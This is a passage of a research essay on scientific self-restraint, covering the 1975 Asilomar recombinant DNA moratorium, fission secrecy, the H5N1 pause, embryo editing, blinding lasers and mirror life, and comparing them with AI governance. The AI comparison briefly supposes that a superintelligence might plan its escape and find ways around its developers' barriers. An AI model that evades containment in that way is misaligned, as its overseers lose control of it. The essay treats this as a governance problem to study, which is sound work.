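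The vote probably overstates the agreement among participants. Cohen objected to approving a text whose wording he had not seen, and the organisers did edit it afterwards. He later said that people with contrary views had been afraid to voice them. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues. He told the historian Charles Weiner that the participants were "a bunch of innocents abroad", since very few had experience handling dangerous microbes.

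### Matching barriers to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles: researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk. Containment uses physical barriers to keep organisms inside the laboratory and biological barriers to stop them from multiplying if they get out.

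| Risk | Example | Physical barriers | Biological barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None specified |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Also no pipetting by mouth, limited access, and safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets | Existing organisms, until safer ones are available |
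| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Also gloves, filters and lower air pressure inside the room | Organisms much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Making the more virulent human pathogens resistant to further antibiotics | Also airlocks, showers on leaving, and treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested organisms that can grow only in the laboratory |

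Some experiments stayed off limits. Scientists were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than ten litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make harmful products.

The two kinds of barrier could partly replace each other, so a laboratory that used weakened bacteria could rely less on its walls and filters. NIH's later rules required one class of weakened *E. coli* to be so fragile that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. But Grace notes that the weakened bacteria later proved hardier than their designers had believed.

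Containment also let scientists do many of the feared experiments at lower risk and then revise the rules. This eased a problem with any early restraint, since stopping feared experiments also holds back the evidence that could show whether the fear is justified.

The moratorium ended gradually after the vote, because experiments of moderate risk required weakened organisms that researchers were still developing. Watson later recalled a delay of a couple of years, during which he "just thought about regulations, not about science".

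### From a statement to a condition of funding

NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference ended, and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines followed in mid-1976. They specified four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money.

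Companies without federal grants did not have to comply, but David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that everyone in the industry followed the committee's recommendations. Grace attributes this to social pressure and commercial incentives, and adds that companies had more money to spend on safety than universities did.

Elected officials also tried to control the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium after Harvard applied to build a laboratory for it. The council later wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate recombinant DNA, according to Distillations, but none became law.

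NIH loosened its rules as evidence of safety built up. In early 1978 Berg drafted a new letter stating that more than 250 studies had found no sign of harm to people or the environment. NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of that year, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations dates the end of mandatory rules to 1981, but Fredrickson described the guidelines a decade later as still governing public and private use of the technology. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) also describes the safety protocols that participants agreed to in 1975 as still in force in the United States.

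### Why the restraint held

The moratorium came at a convenient time, when only a handful of laboratories could do the work but the new method was about to spread it to many more. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees thinks the field's small size made voluntary agreement easier. The field's leaders had also signed the letter, so anyone who went ahead would have defied the people whose approval mattered most to a young biologist's career.

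Laboratories gave up little by stopping, because the letter covered only two types of experiment and everyone knew that a meeting would follow within months. The letter was kept narrow partly to make others more likely to accept it. A laboratory that cheated could therefore gain only a short lead. In the earlier example of two competing teams, a short and narrow pause reduces what a team gains by hurrying alone, and public signatures make each team more confident that the other will be careful.

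Legal and political fears also pushed scientists toward restraint. After Dworkin's talk, they knew that an accident could ruin them or their institutions. Many expected the government to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves.

Funding better explains why scientists later followed the NIH guidelines than why they observed the moratorium. American scientists stopped before NIH had made any rules on recombinant DNA, though some may have guessed that rules were coming.

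The effect of commerce is less clear. Few companies took part in the early discussions, and Rees suspects that commercial pressure and stronger competition would make a similar agreement harder now. But some commercial interest existed even then. Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent in 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. According to Grace, companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. Commerce may therefore be a bigger obstacle to stopping research than to doing it safely.

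### Whether the moratorium and the meeting succeeded

In 2015, Grace studied the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to see what it could teach people worried about AI. She concluded that the moratorium and the meeting largely achieved their immediate aims. Scientists paused, agreed on rules, developed weakened bacteria, and relaxed the rules as they learned more. But recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, so the precautions had little or no disaster to prevent.

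This does not show that the concern was unreasonable, since even a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. Grace found no strong evidence of a near disaster and no strong argument for safety that people at the time should have seen. She tentatively sided with most of the relevant scientists, who had thought the risk worth acting on.

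It is also unclear whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace gives the example of an organism that would escape about once a month without safety procedures that halve the chance. If it causes only stomach aches, the procedures halve the harm. If it would devastate civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. She was unsure whether the scientists would have stopped much of their research if it had looked more dangerous, because many wanted to get back to their experiments and some believed that nobody should constrain science. The case is therefore good evidence that competing scientists can agree on a short pause, but weak evidence that such a pause can prevent a disaster.

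Laboratory safety improved because the guidelines forced many biochemists to learn safer methods. They had entered the field without training in microbiology, and their habits of pipetting by mouth and pouring cultures down the drain horrified colleagues who had worked with dangerous microbes.

### Critics and defenders

Critics object to the topics the organisers left out. Baltimore announced at the opening session that the meeting would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, the historian Susan Wright calls the conference "an inherently political event" that supported an earlier decision to have NIH develop voluntary controls. She argues that the organisers therefore had to exclude the most basic questions about future military, industrial and medical uses.

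The public was absent too. Science for the People, an activist group that included biologists at Harvard and MIT, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely by themselves. The group asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. Participants received copies of the letter but did not formally discuss it. The group's concern was reasonable, because the scientists were judging experiments that they wanted to do. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that researchers tended to consider their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be.

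Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but in the end has produced "reactive distrust". There is good evidence that scientists wanted to keep lawmakers out. Lederberg warned the meeting against letting its recommendations turn into legislation, and Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", because laws would be inflexible.

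It is harder to show that self-regulation caused the distrust. Many people found the research itself frightening, so the angry hearings in Cambridge might have taken place no matter who had written the rules. The outcome there does suggest that scientists had less to fear from the public than they thought. The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist, which heard more than 100 hours of testimony. Its recommendations led the city to adopt the NIH guidelines rather than a ban.

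Berg and Baltimore defended the meeting's narrow scope, and both told Grace that its success depended on keeping to scientific questions. Berg argued in 2004 that the other issues had still been far off, while the health risk had to be addressed before experiments could go ahead. He also believed that scientists earned the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work. Baltimore said of the organisers that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did", though this can't be tested.

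Berg's argument about timing is reasonable for the genetic engineering of people, which was a distant prospect in 1975. It fails for weapons.

### The Soviet weapons programme

Before the meeting, the Soviet Union had launched a secret programme called FERMENT to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, which cites a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. In April 1974, three months before Berg's letter appeared, the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian agency that later led its biological weapons work. Biopreparat's scientists engineered microbes that resisted many antibiotics, which is close to what the letter had asked scientists not to do. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says Soviet scientists also spent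 years trying to create a virus that combined genetic material from different organisms.

Five Soviet scientists attended the meeting in 1975. Their spokesman supported the outcome and said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. But scientists can enforce a norm among themselves only if they find out about violations, and Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

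The Biological Weapons Convention also failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union had signed it but violated it, and the convention provided for no routine inspections. After the meeting, Baltimore discussed with American arms control officials whether the convention covered recombinant DNA, and the convention's members agreed in 1980 that it did. This closed a possible loophole, but the Soviet programme continued.

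### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 meeting and discuss newer risks. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) describes how the organisers tried to correct the earlier meeting's omissions by inviting regulators, social scientists, artists and 60 young researchers, and by putting biological weapons and AI on the agenda. Participants also discussed synthetic cells, including mirror life built from mirror-image molecules, and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

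The meeting produced no joint statement, but over the next three months participants drafted and endorsed 27 "entreaties", or urgent requests for engagement. One condemns the development, stockpiling and use of biological weapons. Another proposes sorting AI models by risk into levels of access to data, much as biosafety levels sort experiments. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that each entreaty needed the support of at least 10% of attendees, or about 30 people. The AI meeting of 2017 had required 90%. A low threshold allows bolder proposals, but an entreaty may represent the views of very few attendees.

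A 2026 Making Science Public blog post, *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, argues that the entreaties are also weaker than the 1975 statement because their signers ask other people to act and commit themselves to nothing. The scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which NIH could turn into rules. This is a fair criticism, though those scientists also had a funding agency whose committee was ready to adopt their promise the next day.

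The historian Luis Campos, who led the anniversary meeting, described three competing accounts of 1975 in his opening address:

- Scientists showed responsibility and governed themselves well.
- Scientists needlessly disrupted their own research.
- An elite served its own interests by excluding others and avoiding regulation.

Scientists did hold back, partly to keep control of their field, so there is evidence for both the praise and the charge of self-interest. The claim that they needlessly harmed science is weaker, because most research continued during the pause and NIH had lifted most restrictions within five years of the meeting. But the political fight afterwards occupied some scientists for years, and in 1977 even Berg called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous".

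### How AI compares

In 2015, Grace saw two main differences between this case and AI. Eminent biologists had led the call for caution, whereas AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI's risks. The biologists also faced immediate risks, while people concerned about AI were mostly preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away. Both differences have since shrunk, as the 2026 statement by employees of frontier developers shows.

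Other differences remain, and they are not the same for autonomous weapons as for superintelligence.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Lethal autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Mostly university biologists | Armies and arms makers | A few large companies |
| Who pays | Mainly NIH | Defence ministries | Investors and customers |
| What would stop | Two types of experiment | Weapons that select people, though states dispute the wording | Large training runs, though nobody knows what size is dangerous |
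| For how long | Seven months | Permanently | Until control is assured, possibly decades |
| Cost of stopping | Delayed research | Military advantage | Revenue and a place in the race |
| Chance of detecting defection | Good in universities, poor in secret programmes | Poor, because software is easy to hide | Fairly good for training, poor for research |
| Safer alternative | Weakened organisms in secure laboratories | A person decides on each attack, which is slower and needs a radio link | Less capable or specialised AI |

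The moratorium is a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. The organisers of the 1975 meeting could leave military uses off the agenda and still agree on safety rules for universities. A rule on autonomous weapons has to restrain armies, so the Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer comparison.

Superintelligence has more in common with the biologists' case, because its developers also fear losing control of what they make. But no single organisation funds most frontier AI and can attach conditions to the money, as NIH did. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out that most AI developers work for private companies rather than universities. Their employers would lose far more from a pause than a biology department did in 1974. Frontier developers are also secretive, which would make a broken agreement harder to spot.

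Containment is also harder for AI. Scientists can test a weakened strain of bacteria by counting how many survive. Bacteria do not plan their escape, but a superintelligence might find ways around its barriers that its developers had not imagined. People can also deliberately undo safeguards once a model is public. Rice University gives the example of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences. Its developers left known human viruses out of the training data, but within a month of publication a user had put them back and shared the altered model online.

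The biologists started with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence came in. This approach could suit AI better than a single decision to stop or go ahead. It worked for recombinant DNA because researchers could learn from small, contained experiments. AI developers can learn in the same way from weaker models, but tests on those models may not show how a much more capable system would behave.

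Berg and his colleagues also set a condition for resuming work that a conference could plausibly declare met within a year. An equivalent condition for superintelligence would be proof that people can control it, and there is no agreed test for that yet.

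## Other cases in which scientists held back

The biologists of 1974 had the support of their field's leaders, little money at stake and a date by which their pause would probably end. Other scientists have tried to hold back without these advantages, and an early attempt failed because one laboratory refused to join.

### Nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wondered whether an atom struck by one neutron might release two, which could strike two more atoms and start a powerful chain reaction. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unimpressed, because the reactions he then had in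 mind could not work. Szilard complained that many people would consider action "premature" until it was too late, a dilemma that Collingridge described 45 years later.

News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. In the letter, which survives, he warned that splitting uranium might release neutrons and lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He added that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would cable if they decided anything. No cable came for eight weeks. In the meantime Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own uranium research without mentioning secrecy. In March Joliot-Curie's team published its discovery that fission does release neutrons.

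Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's view, and the Columbia group asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until they clearly posed no danger. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Niels Bohr, two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised support.

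Joliot replied that the plan was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's results, which were harmless. According to Weart, Joliot also believed in open science, needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

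Later in April Joliot told Szilard that he agreed with a pact in principle, but that it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research. A player in an assurance game reasons this way when trust is low, although Joliot's need for money suggests that he might have published even with better assurances. The US Department of Energy's OSTI also attributes the collapse of self-censorship largely to his refusal. His team's next paper, which overestimated the number of neutrons released, helped start official nuclear research in Britain and Germany.

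The outbreak of war in September 1939 silenced scientists in Britain, France and Germany. In the United States, which was still neutral, physicists imposed censorship on themselves in mid-1940. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee showed sensitive papers to only a few researchers and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates, so authors would still get credit. Within weeks it controlled everything that American physicists published on the subject, without government help.

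Fermi had by then agreed to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured this wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he urged Stalin to begin work on a bomb.

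Breit's system shows that scientists can enforce a norm quickly if editors cooperate and everyone fears the same enemy. It is a poor precedent for restraint in developing a capability, because the physicists continued their work while hiding it from Germany, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945.

### Bird flu research from 2012 to 2017

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. That year Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both submitted papers to journals, which asked an American advisory board to review the papers for security risks. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*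 notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research at that stage because of possible misuse. The board first recommended removing details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012.

In January 2012 the two researchers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they also promised not to experiment with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. After several extensions, the pause lasted a year. The signers included the scientists best able to do the research. As in 1974, a university laboratory had little to gain from secretly breaking the agreement.

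The signers also decided when to end the pause. In their letter of 23 January 2013, quoted in *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* (MDedge, 2013), they admitted that only some countries had met its aims. *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (CIDRAP News, 2013) reports that they supported resuming work in countries that had addressed the safety issues. In practice, funding determined who could restart. Kawaoka relied on American grants and had to wait for new federal rules, but Fouchier told WFDD, a public radio station, that he had other money and would probably begin within weeks.

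In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new system for reviewing proposals was ready. The government's pause lasted about three times as long as the scientists' own, but it bound only researchers who wanted US government funding.

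Both pauses came too late to stop Fouchier and Kawaoka from making the dangerous viruses. The voluntary pause gave governments time to write rules, but no one can know whether it prevented an accident.

### Inheritable gene editing since 2015

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier to edit the genes of human embryos. Anyone born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to their descendants. In March 2015 two groups of scientists published appeals against using the technique to make babies. One group included Berg and Baltimore, who had helped to organise the 1975 meeting. That December an international summit called it irresponsible to do this until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

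In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several American scientists had known about his plans and some had advised against them, but none had alerted the public. A community norm can hardly deter anyone if the people who learn of a violation keep it to themselves.

A Chinese court then sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). In *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, Foong (2025) reports that China also changed its law, and that He has since returned to gene editing research without government support.

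In March 2019 scientists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing (Genetic Literacy Project, *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing*, 2019). They wanted countries to agree not to approve pregnancies with edited embryos unless certain conditions were met. The director of NIH backed them, but scientists were divided, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*.

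The United States already had something close to a moratorium. For about a decade, Congress has included a provision of about 100 words in its annual spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, which effectively makes such pregnancies illegal. Patent owners also apply pressure. The Broad Institute, which licenses important versions of CRISPR, told Undark that its written licences forbid changes to inheritable human genes.

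The technique still has a serious safety problem. CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells but not others. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result does not show that the rest are sound. In a 2020 report, American and British scientific academies said it was hard to imagine a test that would solve this.

Few patients need the technique, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can test several embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen US births a year would involve parents who could not avoid passing on one of 19 single-gene disorders. This helps to explain why the restraint has held fairly well since 2018, and why some entrepreneurs are more interested in making children taller or more intelligent. The researcher Ben Hurlbut, who has also criticised the self-regulation of 1975, suspects that if some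 parents did this, others would feel pressure to follow, which would resemble an arms race between families.

Start-ups are now challenging this restraint. One company founder told a 2025 meeting in California that with enough money, someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within two years. Three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy estimated that understanding the risks would take more than a decade. They called for a 10-year moratorium in May 2025, in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), and repeated their position in November, after news reports about commercial projects, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

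Research has continued. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in June that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) described Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) responded to such hopes in August by restating the case for waiting at least ten years. The norm restricts pregnancies from edited embryos but allows the laboratory work that makes them more feasible, so it may come under the most pressure once editing is safe.

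### Blinding laser weapons

The ban on blinding lasers is probably the clearest example of early restraint on a weapon, though diplomats played a larger part in it than scientists did. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then held meetings of experts, including eye specialists. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and it took effect in 1998.

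Blinding laser weapons were close to entering service. A Chinese manufacturer offered a portable one, the ZM-87, for sale in 1995, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes. The Pentagon cancelled the American weapon in the same month that the protocol banning blinding lasers was adopted. No army is publicly known to have used them on a large scale since then.

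The protocol does not provide for inspections or ban countries from developing or making such lasers. A country could therefore stockpile them in secret, but it could hardly use one unnoticed, because doctors would recognise the injuries. Autonomous weapons leave no such distinctive wounds, because a bomb does the same damage whether a person or a machine chose the target.

Armies gave up little under the protocol, since they kept lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people. The protocol also allows blinding that happens as a side effect of legitimate use. Its prohibition depends on what a weapon's designers intended, whereas the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons would judge a system by what it can do. A rule based on intent is easier for armies to accept but also easier to evade.

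Blinding lasers might have remained rare without a ban, because an army that can see a soldier well enough to blind him can usually shoot him instead. The protocol banning them at least stopped arms makers from openly competing to sell them.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life uses almost exclusively one of them. A mirror organism would consist entirely of the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems might fail to fight mirror bacteria, and that viruses that normally kill bacteria might not recognise them. Most antibiotics would not work on them either. Mirror bacteria could therefore infect people, animals and crops, and spread through the environment like an invasive species.

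On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* urging researchers not to create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* notes that they included two Nobel laureates and backed the warning with a 299-page technical report. As in 1974, some of those asking for restraint had to give up their own plans. Two of the signers wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology, and that it was probably 10 to 30 years away.

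The warning seems to have worked so far. Its signers do not believe anyone is still trying to create mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. ECOticias reports that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to support such work, and that a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders that could lead to stronger government action.

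Scientists give up little by not creating mirror life. WHO finds few foreseeable benefits in it beyond satisfying curiosity. Mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without living mirror bacteria. Nobody can create mirror life yet, so the fact that nobody has done it is little evidence of what will happen when the work is easier. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing.

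Scientists disagree about how far short of a mirror cell research should stop. The dispute centres on the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that builds proteins in every cell. It could make mirror-image drugs easier to produce, but a mirror cell would also need one. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that a limit should be set well before the final bad outcome, because otherwise even a small violation would leave the world at risk. The proposed limits on AI training runs follow the same reasoning.

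*A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes a workshop of about 125 people in October 2025, many of them biosafety officers, scientists and policy analysts. Of those polled, 27% supported prohibiting research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed it and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering rules. Gillum and colleagues propose "evidence gates", scientific milestones chosen in advance at which work would pause for a review. These would suit research that advances through a long series of small steps, provided that researchers report when they reach a milestone.

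Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that fragments of mirror protein have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. He considers drug-resistant germs a greater threat. Researchers can safely test parts of this dispute with mirror molecules. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the science and its risks. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life, which might reveal an escape but not necessarily a laboratory project before anything escaped.

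### How the cases compare

| Case | What people restrained | Who could defect | Could others see it? | Money or military stakes | How long it lasted | What ended or secured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Publication of results | A few physics laboratories | Yes, in journals | Nuclear power and bombs | A few weeks | Joliot's refusal ended it |
| Fission, 1940 | Publication of results | American physicists | Yes, by editors | Victory in war | Through the war | Journals, then government secrecy |
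| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Universities and secret state programmes | Only in universities | Small at first | Seven months | Safety rules tied to grants |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Use and transfer | Armies and arms makers | Use, but not stockpiles | Modest military value | Since 1995 | A treaty |
| H5N1, 2012 | Making the virus spread better in mammals | Flu laboratories | Mostly through publication | Research grants | One year, then three years for US funding | The signers ended it, and reviews replaced the funding pause |
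| Gene editing, 2015 | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Clinics and start-ups | Often only after a birth | A small medical market, perhaps a large one for enhancement | Three years until the first known violation | Prison in China and a spending rule in America |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Creating mirror organisms | Nobody yet | Uncertain | Small | Since 2024 | Funders' refusals, but no treaty |

Restraint seems to have lasted longest where people had little to gain by breaking it. The danger of the technology explains less. Nuclear fission was the most destructive of these technologies to be developed, yet physicists limited only what they published about it. The ban on blinding lasers, which were far less dangerous, has lasted for three decades.

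Restraint was also easier when people could give up the dangerous thing and keep a closely related useful one. Armies kept their other lasers, doctors can still edit patients' genes in ways their children will not inherit, and chemists can still make mirror molecules. Joliot, by contrast, could not easily have published the physics of nuclear power while hiding the physics of bombs.

Norms rarely lasted without formal power to back them, which usually came from journal editors, grant agencies, courts or treaties. The norm against creating mirror life may show that approval and funding decisions alone can sustain a norm, but it is only two years old.

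These patterns are suggestive at best. The table has only seven rows, and there are at least as many possible explanations for the differences between them. The two fission cases are not independent, because the same physicists took part in both. All the cases are famous, often because a respected scientist spoke up or someone broke the rule. Where restraint lasted, it is usually impossible to say whether anyone would otherwise have gone ahead.

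### Restraint that people forget

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has looked for less famous cases and compiled a list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need further analysis. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back, because weapons that were built are much more memorable than those that were only planned. Few people remember Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Countries considered or started roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a weapon.

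The longer list partly corrects for the bias towards famous cases, but it includes accidents and mistakes as well as deliberate restraint. For example, English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other technologies on the list may simply have been bad. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars, which buyers saw as more masculine, but weak batteries may have mattered more. Estimating how often restraint succeeds would also require a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to restrain.

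Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish. He claims only that in a few cases, concern about risks, treaties or public opinion influenced decisions to hold back, so technical failure is not the only thing that stops a technology. The evidence supports this, and the blinding laser protocol is a good example.

Maas is less hopeful about AI. In his account, a country or organisation was more likely to hold back on its own when development was long and uncertain with no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled the technology, or when the public disliked it. The first two conditions are largely absent in AI, because companies can sell each new model and compete with each other. He therefore treats restraint as a backup strategy and does not present the historical cases as a reliable plan.

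### Did other scientists support bans?

The 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons cited other scientists' example to encourage AI researchers. It claimed that chemists and biologists had broadly supported successful agreements against chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists had supported the treaties against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space.

Biologists are the strongest example of scientists holding back. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and others campaigned against biological weapons in the 1960s, and the United States gave up its programme in 1969. But the Soviet biological weapons programme showed that a government needs only a minority of a profession to develop a weapon.

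Chemists were slow to oppose chemical weapons. Fritz Haber, a future Nobel laureate, directed Germany's first large chlorine attack in 1915. In the 1920s the American Chemical Society opposed ratification of the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. Chemists later supported the full ban of 1993, but it came long after the weapons had killed tens of thousands of people. The ban has not fully succeeded either, since Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after joining.

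The letter offers no evidence of what most physicists thought about either treaty. It also leaves out the atomic bomb, which many of the leading physicists of the 1940s helped build. The treaties on space weapons and blinding lasers are its best precedents for acting before a weapon is in wide use, but governments and campaigners were mainly responsible for the laser ban. Those precedents are better evidence for early restraint by states than for the idea that a scientific community can bring it about.

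## Pledges, refusals and treaty talks on lethal autonomous weapons

AI researchers made their first large attempt to restrain autonomous weapons in July 2015 with the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which held up chemists, biologists and physicists as examples. Toby Walsh and others announced it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. By an early count, 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people had signed it, among them Demis Hassabis, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. By a later count, it had 34,378 signatures.

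### What the 2015 letter asked for

The signers defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", which excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. They called for a ban only on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would presumably still allow a ship's missile defences. But they did not explain when a weapon counts as offensive, even though an invader and the country under attack could use the same drone to hunt soldiers.

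The signers argued for the ban because they expected such weapons to be feasible within years rather than decades. They thought a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with them. Because the weapons need no rare materials, the signers expected every significant army to mass-produce them cheaply, and terrorists, dictators and warlords to get them after that. They admitted that machines could spare the lives of their owner's soldiers, but thought this would also make it easier to go to war.

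The prediction that autonomous weapons would be cheap has held up better than the prediction that a major power would start the race. Ukrainian firms added autonomy to their drones because of Russian jamming, and did not need a great power to go first. If one major power can start a race by itself, the proposed ban would also be fragile, because any such power could defeat it by staying out.

The signers compared AI researchers with chemists and biologists to appeal to a community norm. They wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and do not want others to "tarnish their field", since a public backlash could deprive society of the benefits of AI. The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers later supported the claim about their attitudes, but it could not show how they would act under pressure from an employer or a government.

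### Three objections to a ban

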